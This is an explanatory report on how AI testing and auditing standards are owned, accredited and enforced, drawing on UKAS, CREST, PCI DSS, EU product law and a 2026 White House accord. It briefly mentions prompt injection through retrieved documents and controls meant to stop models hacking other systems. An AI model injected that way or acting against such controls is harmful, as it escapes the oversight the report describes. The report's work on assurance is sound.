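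Researchers have started to add checks on the system itself. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) contrasts ISO/IEC 42001 with a catalogue from the German research organisation Fraunhofer that guides an assessor step by step through one AI system's technical properties. *CEDAR-42001* (2026) starts from the findings of an ISO/IEC 42001 audit and adds a separate security diagnosis of a physical system such as a robotaxi. The diagnosis never changes the audit verdict. Keeping the two results separate seems wise, since a reader can then see that a company passed its process audit but its vehicle still had a weakness.

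### Who holds the votes

The owner's rules determine whose concerns the standard reflects. ISO's members are national standards bodies, each with one vote regardless of the country's size. A draft becomes an international standard if at least two-thirds of the committee's participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Each national body decides its position in its own committee, where most members are volunteers whose employers pay for their time. A large company can afford to put staff on committees in a dozen countries, while a consumer group may struggle to fund a single representative.

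The best-known abuse came in 2007, when Microsoft sought fast-track approval from ISO and IEC for the file format behind its Office documents. More than twenty companies, many of them Microsoft partners, joined the Swedish committee just before it voted, and Microsoft admitted that an employee had offered partners marketing support in return. The Swedish institute annulled its vote, officially because one participant had voted twice. In the international ballot, the draft got only 53% of participating members' votes, but it passed in 2008 after revisions.

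Companies can usually capture a standard without overt manipulation. The people who know most about testing AI models mostly work for the companies that sell them, so a committee that accepts whoever turns up will be full of their employees. The standard's owner can counter this by reserving seats for customers, independent laboratories and people affected by the systems, and by paying their expenses.

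The main kinds of owner differ roughly as follows.

| Owner | Speed | Who takes part in drafting | Cost of reading the text | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal standards body, such as ISO | Often about three years per standard | Experts from national committees, with comments on drafts | Usually 100 to 200 Swiss francs | National bodies |
| Industry group, such as AIUC's consortium | Months | Members and invited experts | Often free | Members or the founding company |
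| Professional institute, such as the AICPA | About a year for SOC 2, after long delay | Mostly the profession, with public comment | Criteria free, detailed guidance sold | Committees of the institute |
| Government | 15 months from first draft to publication for the Orange Book | Anyone or almost nobody, as officials choose | Free, if published | Officials |

Each of these owners has a weakness. The AICPA's members earn fees from the reports that its criteria define. Industry groups can change their rules very quickly. ISO charges people to find out what a certificate means, even though the certificate is supposed to inform the public.

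BS 7799 had several owners in turn. Companies and a government department drafted it, BSI made it a national standard, and ISO and IEC made it an international one. An AI scheme could follow the same path and have a usable text early. But the first drafters' choices may last, because a fast-track procedure starts from a nearly finished document and gives other countries little chance to rethink it. This risk matters for AI, where the joint ISO and IEC committee has published 34 standards and is developing 41 more, according to Digital Watch's *International Organization for Standardization*.

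### The unpublished American framework

A government can write a testing standard faster than a committee can, but it can also keep the standard from the public. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that gave officials 60 days to write a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced AI models before release. A White House official told Semafor that they finished on time. On 4 August the government went through the text with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller companies. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the government had no plans to publish it.

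Under the order, developers can submit a model up to 30 days before its release, but the framework is not a licensing requirement. Companies may still feel some pressure to take part, because in June the government had put two Anthropic models under export controls, which effectively took them off the market until the company improved their security.

There are good reasons to keep some of the testing secret. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests models for the government, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* says developers may hand over models with their safeguards reduced or removed, for tests that can take place in classified settings. Publishing the test prompts would make them much less useful for testing,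 and attackers could copy the ones that worked. Publishing the results could also reveal trade secrets or what the government knows about weapons.

These reasons apply much less to the rules. Officials could say which models are eligible, what kinds of danger they test for, how they reach a verdict and who sees it, without revealing any prompts. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other organisations made roughly this distinction in a letter to Trump on 9 September, when the framework was still unpublished. They accepted that some portions might have to stay confidential but asked for the standards, requirements, structure and operational details. The signatories ranged from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the liberal Center for American Progress.

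Secrecy about the rules is hardest on companies that were not at the meeting. Semafor noted that they might have to decide whether to join a process they could not read about. The letter warned that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could lead to regulatory capture and entrench their models. Those companies can object to a requirement that is costly for them, but small developers can't because they haven't seen it.

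The framework also can't be the basis of a certificate while it is secret. Other laboratories could not repeat the tests, an outside accreditation body could not judge whether a laboratory was competent to run them, and customers would not know what a good result meant. Disputes over unclear terms, like the one over "named objects" in the Orange Book, would be settled in private and differently for different companies.

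Even the secretive NSA took comments on a draft of the Orange Book and published the criteria. For AI, the government could publish the rules, keep the prompts secret, and let a few outside experts with security clearances inspect the prompts and report publicly on their quality.

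## Accrediting the assessors

Once a standard is public, any company, competent or not, can offer to test against it. Customers can rarely tell good laboratories from poor ones, because their reports look much alike. Accreditation bodies check the assessors on the customers' behalf. For AI, they can already check how an assessor is managed, but they have few ways to check whether its results are correct.

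### How UKAS accredits an assessor

UKAS, Britain's national accreditation body, follows much the same procedure for laboratories and certifiers. Its *General Principles for the Assessment of Conformity Assessment Bodies* (2021), an edition it has since replaced, describes the procedure in detail.

The applicant first names the tasks for which it wants accreditation, which have to be as specific as the entries on BSI's schedule. In June 2026, for example, UKAS listed AI management systems separately from information security on its schedule for the certifier TUV UK, and marked which kinds of work an office in Croydon handles. "AI testing" would be too vague. If UKAS has never accredited anybody for a standard, it may have to set up a development project first, which takes time and costs the applicant money.

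UKAS then chooses a lead assessor, who normally examines how the applicant manages its work, and technical assessors who know the field. The applicant learns their names early enough to object to a conflict of interest. The team reads the applicant's manuals, procedures and records. An inexperienced applicant can ask for a pre-assessment to identify the main gaps. UKAS may not advise on how to close them, because it would later be judging its own advice.

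After reviewing the documents, the team watches the applicant work. It usually watches a laboratory carry out a test on the laboratory's own premises, and it accompanies a certifier to an audit of a client. Where the law allows only accredited bodies to do the work, UKAS can grant accreditation based on other evidence and witness the first real job afterwards.

A laboratory can follow its procedure perfectly and still get wrong results. Proficiency tests are meant to detect this. They resemble interlaboratory trials, but their purpose is to check the laboratories, by comparing each one's results with a reference value or with those of similar laboratories, as UKAS's *Proficiency Testing Provider Accreditation* explains. The laboratory standard, ISO/IEC 17025, requires laboratories to take part in such comparisons "where available and appropriate", according to *The general position of inter-laboratory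 comparisons* (2022), a guide from BMTA, a British trade association for testing and measurement. An AI laboratory could therefore gain accreditation without taking a proficiency test if nobody runs a suitable one. It would still need another way to monitor its results, a requirement that UKAS (2026) repeats in a draft of its new policy on the subject.

The team looks at only a sample of the applicant's work, and warns the applicant that the team may have missed some faults. A new applicant has up to three months to show that it has corrected any faults the team found. A UKAS employee who took no part in the assessment then decides whether to accredit the applicant.

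Accreditation runs for four years. UKAS usually returns after six months and then every year, sometimes with little or no notice, and has to cover every technical activity at least once in the cycle. If an assessor falls short, UKAS can suspend it, normally for up to three months, or up to nine in exceptional cases. UKAS withdraws accreditation if the assessor doesn't fix the problem or if UKAS finds that its senior managers lack integrity. It publishes the names of assessors it has suspended or removed.

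Much of this procedure would work for AI today, but some of it depends on a settled test method:

| Stage | What UKAS can check without a settled method | What it needs one for |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Legal status, staff, locations | Naming the exact test in the scope |
| Document review | Impartiality, confidentiality, record-keeping | Judging whether the written procedure is sound |
| Witnessing | Whether staff follow their own procedure | Judging whether they should have done something else |
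| Proficiency test | Whether testers find faults that the organiser planted | Comparing measurements between laboratories |
| Surveillance | Whether staff, equipment and ownership have changed | Noticing that results have drifted |

An accreditation body that skipped the last column could end up accrediting a well-organised laboratory whose results are worthless.

### How Britain approved penetration testers

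Penetration testers break into a client's computers with permission and report how they did it. Like the American tiger teams of the 1970s, they have no fixed method. Britain still came to approve them, mostly by examining individual testers.

The British government first became involved as a customer for security testing. Around 2000, CESG, the part of the intelligence agency GCHQ that protected official systems, set up CHECK, a scheme under which approved companies could test government networks. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which absorbed CESG in 2016, now runs it. A CHECK company needs at least one qualified team leader, and its testers need security clearance because they will see sensitive systems. The company also has to show the NCSC how it works and what its reports look like, and send in reports on its CHECK tests.

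CESG originally examined team leaders in a practical test it called an assault course. Candidates attacked a network that the examiners had prepared, so the examiners knew which weaknesses it contained. The test resembled a proficiency test, except that it judged a person instead of a laboratory.

Private customers had no equivalent, and testing companies founded CREST to provide one. The body, whose name originally stood for Council of Registered Ethical Security Testers, dates from 2006, as Tarre (2026) notes in *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms*. It developed examinations at three levels:

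- Practitioner, a written test of basic knowledge
- Registered, a practical test on prepared systems
- Certified, a harder test with practical and written parts, for which candidates specialise in either networks or web applications

CREST also assesses companies. A member submits its testing methods and its rules for vetting staff, protecting clients' data and handling complaints. It must also have insurance and sign a code of conduct that allows CREST to discipline it.

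The government later stopped running its own assault course and accepted outside examinations instead. CREST's Registered level could qualify somebody as a CHECK team member, and its Certified level as a team leader. Two smaller bodies, the Tiger Scheme and the Cyber Scheme, offered alternatives. The NCSC still decided which companies could test government systems. More recently, it has begun to require professional titles from the UK Cyber Security Council, which depend on a tester's experience as well as exam results.

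Prepared targets, like AI benchmarks, can become known in advance. In August 2020 somebody posted folders of notes on CREST's examinations to GitHub, a site for sharing software. The Register, a technology news site, reported that NCC Group, one of the largest British testing companies, confirmed that some of its training material was among them. A candidate who has read notes on the target can pass without being able to attack an unfamiliar one. Examiners therefore have to keep building new targets, which is expensive for an industry body whose members would like cheap exams.

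There is little public evidence on whether certified testers find more flaws than uncertified ones. Still, passing an exam on a prepared network shows that a person can find at least some real weaknesses, which a review of the company's paperwork can't show.

### CREST's standard for testers of AI systems

On 25 August 2026 CREST extended its company accreditation to firms that test systems built on generative AI. Its chief executive, Nick Benson, told Tarre that clients of CREST's member firms wanted to know more about the firms' qualifications for this work. A firm must already hold CREST's accreditation for penetration testing or apply for both together. CREST then assesses the firm's expertise, staff, methods, tools and quality controls, and the evidence it uses to support its conclusions.

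The standard covers the whole system around a model: its instructions, data sources, memory, tools, and any other software that acts on its output. This is sensible, because prompt injection can come through any document the model retrieves. But it remains a standard for security testers, so a firm could meet it without knowing how to measure invented answers or test whether a model can help design a weapon.

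Benson said that firms can now develop their policies in line with the standard and demonstrate their abilities through independent assessment. Each firm still uses its own methods, so two accredited firms could test the same chatbot and find different flaws. CREST's older examinations partly compensate for this in ordinary penetration testing. The AI standard also covers practitioners' competence, but Tarre mentions no new practical examination. CREST could create one fairly easily by planting twenty weaknesses in an AI agent and counting how many a candidate finds.

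Testers also use AI. CREST cites research in which 69% of penetration-testing providers already used it, and in July it introduced a separate standard for how they use it. If an AI tool finds most of the flaws, examining people without the tool is a poor way to assess the firm's work, and the firm's ability could change suddenly when the tool's developer updates the model. An accreditation body might then have to test the firm and its tools together, and repeat the test after major updates.

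### ISO/IEC 42006, the rules for AI management auditors

Certifiers of AI management systems have more detailed rules than firms that test AI. The rules are in ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025 (ISO/IEC, 2025), which adds to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for management-system certifiers. India's accreditation body, NABCB, reproduces many of ISO/IEC 42006's clauses in a form for applicants, the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026).

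Each auditor needs a university-level education or equivalent, at least four years of full-time work in IT or data protection, and at least one year of work with AI. They also need 24 hours of training and recent experience of at least ten audit days or three audits of management systems. The team as a whole must know both the kind of AI involved and the business that uses it, so a specialist in image recognition would not be enough for a bank's chatbot.

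Several clauses concern the certifier as a company. It must not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on AI management, information security, data protection or risk management. It must not outsource the audits, although it can hire individual outside auditors. If a client withholds source code or data, the certifier must decide whether it can audit properly without them, and it must not go ahead if it can't. It also needs insurance or similar cover in proportion to its clients' turnover, which could be hard for a small certifier to get if a leading AI developer became a client.

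These rules mostly set minimum numbers of years, hours and audits. They are easy to check, but somebody can spend a year on AI projects without learning how to recognise a bad evaluation. ISO/IEC 42006 does require certifiers to show their auditors' knowledge and skills, including, "where applicable", through audits witnessed by another competent auditor. A stricter scheme could test whether auditors find faults planted in a fictional company's records, such as a test report whose prompts don't match the product.

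The drafters also faced a shortage of experienced people. A team leader should have taken part in three ISO/IEC 42001 audits under someone who had already conducted three, a requirement nobody could meet at the start. For up to two years after the year of publication, experience with ISO/IEC 27001 audits counts instead, so the first team leaders will know information security better than AI.

UKAS had begun a pilot before ISO/IEC 42006 came out. By September 2025 it was watching audits in Britain, the United States, China and India. UKAS reported that seven certifiers were close to finishing and twelve more were applying. BSI finished first and announced its accreditation on 17 November 2025 (BSI, 2025), almost two years after ISO/IEC 42001 appeared. BMTA published *BSI achieves first UKAS accreditation for AI management system certification* (2026) on 27 January 2026, which probably explains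 why the event is sometimes dated to that month.

In its announcement, BSI claims only to be the first certifier accredited by UKAS for the standard, and it also mentions a Dutch accreditation. BMTA therefore goes too far in calling the UKAS accreditation the world's first. ISOQAR, another British certifier, had UKAS accreditation by March 2026, according to Manufacturing Chemist's *ISOQAR among first UK bodies to gain UKAS accreditation* (2026). UKAS has since ended the pilot and now handles applications through its ordinary operations team (UKAS's *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)*).

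The pilot shows that an accreditation body can expand into AI fairly quickly when it has a standard to work from. But UKAS confirmed only that BSI can audit how a company manages AI. Accrediting a laboratory to measure how often a model gives harmful responses would be a separate process and would need a test method that doesn't exist yet.

### California's two laws

California is setting up a state system for approving AI auditors through two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. SB 813 covers independent verification organizations (IVOs), and AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors with rules on their independence, transparency and integrity (Fox-Sowell, 2026, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*).

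*SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the application requirements and the criteria for designating an IVO. The agency must consider whether applicants can assess an AI system's risks, have enough technical staff, manage conflicts of interest and stay free of the assessed company's control. It must also write procedures for suspending or removing an IVO, for reasons including misleading audit reports, poor records and lapses in cybersecurity. Cybersecurity matters because an IVO may hold a developer's secrets.

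The 2028 deadline applies to the rules, and the law sets no date for designating the first IVO. It also doesn't require developers to hire one. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under a standard identified through the law is relevant evidence but doesn't decide the case.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) describes a version of the bill from two months earlier, in which a seven-member commission would have written two sets of standards for AI systems. One would have set the minimum for complying with state law, and the other would have described systems that went well beyond it. Several technology trade associations opposed the bill. The final law drops the commission and its two sets of standards, but working groups of engineers from competing AI companies, safety experts and others will help the agency identify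 existing standards.

California may approve assessors before it has settled what they should measure. Each applicant proposes its own benchmarks, metrics and methods, and the law doesn't require them to choose the same ones. The agency could reduce the problem by giving all applicants the same prepared AI system to assess. It could then compare their findings even if their methods differed.

AB 1405 requires the registry by 1 January 2029 and then bars unregistered auditors from conducting covered audits. SB 813 defines a covered audit as an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law. If the registry follows that definition, a security firm could still test chatbots for private clients by attacking them, without registering. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an article by the Transparency Coalition,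 which testified on the California bills, describes the ban more broadly, as covering any AI audit.

The ban could make it hard for new auditors to get experience, because they can't legally practise on real covered audits until they register. UKAS's solution would suit California too. UKAS accepts a demonstration first, then closely watches the auditor's first real job.

Virginia is at an earlier stage. Its HB 797 directs a legislative commission on technology and science to study IVO licensing and recommend a law, which legislators could consider in early 2027. The draft federal Great American AI Act also contains provisions on verification. If several states write their own criteria before Congress acts, an auditor may have to qualify separately in each. SB 813 directs California's agency to align its criteria with existing audit standards where practicable, which could limit duplication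 if other states do the same.

### Why Britain started with people

In September 2025, the British government decided against accrediting AI assurance firms straight away. "Assurance" here covers testing, auditing and other ways of showing that an AI system is trustworthy. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts more than 524 companies in the British market, though specialist outside assessors are a fairly small part of it.

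The roadmap compares three ways to raise the quality of their work, as ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025) sets out:

| Route | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Certify or register individual professionals | Firms can show that their staff are qualified | Few courses exist, and AI changes quickly |
| Certify an assurance process, such as a bias audit | Firms soon work more consistently | Costly for small firms, and the requirements may date |
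| Accredit whole firms through UKAS | Buyers get a recognised sign of competence and impartiality | Too few technical standards to accredit against |

The government put certification of professionals first. According to Tech Monitor, it rejected process certification in the short term as too complex, lengthy and expensive, citing cybersecurity, where the time and cost of approval had kept many firms out. It also did not consider accreditation of firms viable yet. The law firm Burges Salmon describes both as longer-term goals. Even for individuals, the government thought it might be too early for a regulated register with a professional standard, and wanted to begin with a voluntary code of ethics and a framework of skills.

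Later events support both reasons. UKAS accredited BSI two and a half months later, in one of the few parts of AI assurance that had an international standard. Most other parts still lack one. Britain's experience with CHECK also supports starting with people, because an examiner can test whether somebody is good at breaking into a network without prescribing how to do it.

Progress has been slow, though. In June 2026 the government backed an AI Assurance Consortium under BCS, the British professional body for computing. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) lists the consortium's first-year tasks as writing the code and the skills framework, and working out what information assessors need from clients. A professional certificate would come later, probably starting with AI auditors. PECB (2026), a certification company, gained UKAS accreditation on 18 August to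 certify people who implement or audit ISO/IEC 42001 systems. So the first accredited qualification of this kind covers management systems, and there isn't yet one for people who test models.

Qualified staff don't guarantee good work either, because a firm can give excellent testers two days for a job that needs two weeks. Britain will eventually need to assess firms as well as their staff, as CHECK and CREST have done from early on.

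### How high to set the bar

If accreditation requirements are low, weak assessors get the same title as strong ones, and customers have little reason to pay more for better work. Strict requirements cause queues and high prices, and leave developers with few assessors to choose from. American manufacturers had this problem when OSHA in effect accepted only UL and Factory Mutual. AI has an additional difficulty because many of the best testers work for the developers or used to.

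A rough calculation shows how much depends on the quality of the entry test. Suppose 40 firms apply to an accreditation body, which gives each an AI system with planted flaws. Twenty strong firms have a 90% chance of finding any given flaw, and twenty weak ones have a 60% chance. If each flaw is an independent trial, the average numbers that pass are:

| Pass mark | Strong firms that pass, of 20 | Weak firms that pass, of 20 |
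|---|---|---|
| 7 of 10 flaws | 19.7 | 7.6 |
| 8 of 10 | 18.6 | 3.3 |
| 9 of 10 | 14.7 | 0.9 |
| 10 of 10 | 7.0 | 0.1 |
| 24 of 30 | 19.5 | 0.3 |

With ten flaws, the body must either admit several weak firms or reject many strong ones. Requiring a perfect score keeps out nearly all the weak firms but also rejects 13 of the 20 strong ones. With thirty flaws and the same 80% pass mark, the body can admit almost all the strong firms and almost none of the weak. In practice, the test would separate firms less cleanly, because the flaws would resemble one another and some firms would fall between strong and weak. But an accreditation body worried about its pass mark would often do better to pay for a longer test.

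Requirements such as years of experience or large insurance policies are a worse way to be strict, because they keep out new and small firms whether or not those firms can find flaws. An accreditation body can help such firms by offering narrow scopes, so that a five-person laboratory that is very good at testing for data leaks can be accredited for that alone.

How strict accreditation should be also depends on who a mistake would harm. If an assessor overlooks a chatbot's invented answers, the company that bought the chatbot will probably notice and can complain to the accreditation body. If an assessor overlooks a model's ability to help with biological weapons, people who had no part in the purchase could be harmed, and nobody might notice the mistake in time to prevent it. For tests of dangerous abilities, a scheme should therefore accept a shortage of assessors rather than accredit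 weak ones.

California can be strict at first, because no developer needs an IVO to release a model. The agency could designate three or four organizations in 2028 and add more as the tests improve. Illinois has less freedom to be strict, since it already requires large developers of frontier models to undergo an annual independent audit, and a shortage of good auditors there would pressure the state to accept poor ones.

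## Giving the certificate consequences

Accreditation shows that an assessor is competent, but it doesn't give companies a reason to hire one. Payment-card companies created that reason through contracts. For connected household devices, governments first published a voluntary code and later made parts of it law. AI developers now face political and legal demands for audits before anyone has agreed how to carry them out.

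### How card companies enforce PCI DSS

In 2001 Visa started a security programme for businesses that handle its customers' card numbers. Mastercard, American Express, Discover and JCB ran their own programmes, so a shop that took all five cards had to follow several overlapping lists of rules. In December 2004 the companies agreed on a joint text, the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). In September 2006 they founded the PCI Security Standards Council to maintain it.

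The standard has twelve main requirements, such as encrypting card numbers that travel over public networks and testing systems regularly. It also forbids shops from keeping a card's three-digit security code once the bank has approved the payment. An assessor can check this by searching the shop's database.

Card companies usually have contracts with the shops' banks, known as acquirers, rather than with the shops themselves. Each acquirer has a contract with its shops. When a shop breaks the rules, the card company fines the acquirer, which passes the fine on to the shop. An acquirer can also stop handling a shop's card payments, and few retailers could survive that for long.

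The evidence a shop must provide depends mainly on how many payments it takes. Visa's levels are roughly these:

| Level | Visa payments a year | Usual evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | More than 6 million | Yearly on-site assessment and quarterly network scans |
| 2 | 1 million to 6 million | Yearly self-assessment questionnaire and quarterly scans |
| 3 | 20,000 to 1 million online | Yearly self-assessment questionnaire and quarterly scans |
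| 4 | Fewer than these | Whatever the acquirer requires, often a questionnaire |

Most shops therefore assess themselves, while the companies where a thief could steal the most undergo the expensive assessments. Visa can also move a smaller shop up to level 1 after a breach.

The council trains and approves the outside assessors, and can remove them. Companies that scan networks must also find weaknesses in a test network that the council prepared, an exercise much like the proficiency tests that AI laboratories still lack. National accreditation bodies such as UKAS have no part in this. The council doesn't fine anybody, because the card companies kept that power.

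For the first few years, many large retailers did not comply. In December 2006 Visa announced that it would fine acquirers up to $25,000 a month for each of their largest American merchants that had not shown compliance by the following autumn. It also set aside $20 million to reward acquirers whose merchants complied early. By the end of 2007 about three-quarters of the largest merchants had shown compliance, up from well under half at the end of 2006. Some were probably close to finishing anyway, but the deadline and fines seem to have achieved more in one year than the earlier programmes had in five.

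Liability for fraud can cost a merchant far more than the monthly fines. When thieves steal card numbers, the banks that issued the cards have to cover fraudulent purchases and send out new cards. The card companies' rules let those banks recover part of the cost from the acquirer, which bills the merchant. In 2010, intruders broke into the systems of Genesco, an American shoe and clothing retailer. Visa collected more than $13 million from Genesco's two acquirers, which took the money from Genesco. Genesco sued Visa in 2013, arguing that it had not broken the rules, and later recovered part of the money in a settlement.

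Genesco's case also shows what is wrong with enforcement by contract. Visa helped write the standard, decided that Genesco had violated it, and collected the money before any court heard Genesco's side. A regulator would have been slower but would normally have had to give reasons and allow an appeal. Compliance also did not guarantee safety, since thieves stole card numbers from companies that had passed their assessments.

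A few American states then gave the standard legal force. Nevada passed a law in 2009 requiring businesses that accept payment cards to comply with the current version of PCI DSS. The legislature let a council founded by five card companies change the legal requirements by updating the standard.

AI has no close equivalent of the acquirer. Cloud-computing companies could refuse to host a model without a certificate, but several develop frontier models themselves or have invested in companies that do. They would also lose little if a model harmed strangers, whereas the card companies enforced their rules partly because fraud was costing their member banks money.

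### From a British code to device security laws

In October 2018 the British government published a voluntary code of thirteen guidelines for makers of internet-connected products such as cameras, toys and speakers. The first three were to stop using default passwords, give people a way to report security flaws, and keep software updated.

ETSI, a European standards body for telecommunications, turned the code into a technical specification in 2019 and a European standard, EN 303 645, in June 2020. The standard broke the guidelines into 33 requirements and 35 recommendations. A laboratory could now test a camera against it, but the manufacturer still did not have to submit one.

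Voluntary adoption was slow. The IoT Security Foundation, an industry group, checked manufacturers' websites every year for a public way to report flaws. About one in ten manufacturers had one in 2018, and still fewer than a third did in 2022. A reporting channel costs a company little more than a web page and somebody to read the messages, so expense is unlikely to have been the main obstacle.

Parliament passed a law in December 2022, and its security rules took effect on 29 April 2024. They cover only the first three of the code's thirteen guidelines, and they weaken the one on updates. A manufacturer must publish how long it will provide security updates, but the law sets no minimum period. The government can fine a company up to £10 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

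The law does not require a certificate. The manufacturer issues its own statement of compliance, a first-party declaration, and the government's product-safety office can investigate it. Self-declaration works for these three rules because an inspector can check them with the product and a web browser. It would work less well for the rest of EN 303 645, which includes requirements on encryption and on limiting the ways an attacker could get in.

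The European Union went further with its Cyber Resilience Act. As adopted in 2024, the act covers nearly all products with digital elements, including software, and normally requires at least five years of security updates. Since September 2026, manufacturers have had to report flaws that attackers are exploiting, and most of the other duties begin in December 2027. The maximum fine is €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. Most manufacturers may assess their own products, but the rules are stricter for riskier ones such as smart locks and baby monitors.

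### The American label that shoppers have not seen

The United States chose a voluntary label, the Cyber Trust Mark, for the same kinds of household product. The Biden administration announced it in July 2023, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) adopted the rules in March 2024. The FCC oversees the programme, several private administrators are to issue the labels, and a lead administrator develops the standards and test procedures. The first lead administrator, UL, withdrew in December 2025, partly because the FCC's chairman was concerned about its ties to China, according to the law firm Wiley's *FCC Moves to Implement IoT Labeling Cyber Trust Mark Program*. The FCC named the ioXt Alliance to replace UL in April 2026.

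On 27 October 2026 the FCC asked for comments on how to run the programme. Comments are due by 23 December, according to *FCC weighs three-year security renewals for Cyber Trust Mark products* (2026). Wiley notes that the security requirements, test methods and public register of products still have to be worked out. Olivia Trusty is the commissioner now in charge, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *FCC commissioner hopes Cyber Trust Mark products reach shoppers within a year*.

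More than three years after the announcement, no product carries the label. Some of the delay was political and had little to do with the programme being voluntary. But manufacturers also have less reason to join than they might, because the FCC declined to give participants a "safe harbor" from lawsuits or to override state laws. A manufacturer that displays the mark makes a public claim about security that a customer's lawyer could use after a breach, and gets only a possible sales advantage in return.

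Government purchasing could give companies a stronger reason to seek certification. An executive order of June 2025 required officials to change procurement rules so that federal suppliers of these products would need the mark by 4 January 2027. That is only twelve days after the comment deadline, so the requirement will take effect before any supplier can meet it.

### Presumption of conformity

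European product laws usually state a general goal and leave the technical detail to standards. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies to write a standard for the law, checks the result, and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A standard listed there is called a harmonised standard. Authorities then presume that a product meeting it also meets the legal requirements the standard covers, a rule known as the *presumption of conformity*.

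An authority can rebut the presumption with evidence that the product is unsafe, and the presumption doesn't extend to legal requirements that the standard leaves out. A manufacturer may ignore the standard and prove compliance another way, but few do, because they would have to persuade the authorities that their own solution is good enough.

The Commission can also list a standard with exceptions. In January 2025 it listed EN 18031, a series on the security of internet-connected radio equipment, but withheld the presumption of conformity for products that let users choose not to set a password, an option the standards committees had accepted. The manufacturer of such a product has to go to an outside assessor, known as a notified body.

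Following a harmonised standard can spare a company an outside assessment. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the maker of a smart lock may assess its own product if it fully applies the relevant harmonised standards, and otherwise generally needs a notified body to assess it. Lawmakers are in effect relying on a precise standard to replace part of the assessor's work. This is reasonable for a lock with a fixed list of functions, but riskier if the standard leaves much to judgement, because the company then makes those judgements about its own product.

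### The AI Act's missing standards

The EU's AI Act uses the same system for "high-risk" AI, which includes AI that screens job applicants or assesses creditworthiness. For most high-risk uses named in the Act, providers may assess their own systems. Providers of biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, need a notified body unless they apply harmonised standards.

In May 2023 the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to deliver the standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. The first draft to go out for public comment was prEN 18286, on quality management, in October 2025. That month the two bodies also agreed on exceptional measures to speed up the work, such as skipping a final vote on some drafts. They aimed to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026. The Commission would still have to assess and list the standards before they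 gave any presumption of conformity.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not fill the gap, because a company can earn one by managing AI in line with its own objectives, whereas the AI Act protects people's health, safety and fundamental rights. The European committee therefore wrote its own quality-management standard instead of adopting the international one.

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July and postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act names, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as lifts and toys. When the Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, it cited the late standards as a main reason.

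Companies that had prepared for August 2026 gained little from being ready on time, and others may now expect further delays. Still, the law did produce standards that nobody had managed to write without it. The mistake was setting a date for the duties by assuming the committees could finish them in two years.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred term for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which later statements list as SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers:

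1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep models from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

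The third layer leaves a company a wide choice of assessment. An auditor might read records and interview staff, while an evaluator might spend weeks trying to make the model misbehave, and either would seem to satisfy the accord. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord also doesn't define who is qualified to do the assessment or what independence requires, so two developers could keep the same promise through assessments of very different rigour. She is right about the omission, though her firm sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules.

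The accord initially had no deadlines. Officials and the companies agreed on some at a meeting on 3 December, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies only "will aim" to hold a board committee meeting by the same date, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

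The auditors will therefore arrive up to a month before the minimum standards for the controls they will assess. That could be useful if they comment on drafts, although an auditor who helps write a control shouldn't later judge it. Each company will also set its own standards, as companies did for the controls in a SAS 70 report. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

The accord carries no penalty. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball found no enforcement mechanism in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes the accord as a path towards self-regulation that leaves some questions open. Duball quotes Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who thinks only legal liability, regulation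 and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

Pascal's point about liability fits the history of PCI DSS. Visa's programme was largely ineffective while it relied on goodwill, and a shop that had to pay for fraud had a reason to want a thorough assessor. The accord gives its signatories no such reason, though it does make a broken promise easy to notice. The companies also know that the government can press them informally, since in June it effectively took two Anthropic models off the market. But officials can use this pressure on one company and spare another, so it is a poor substitute for a rule.

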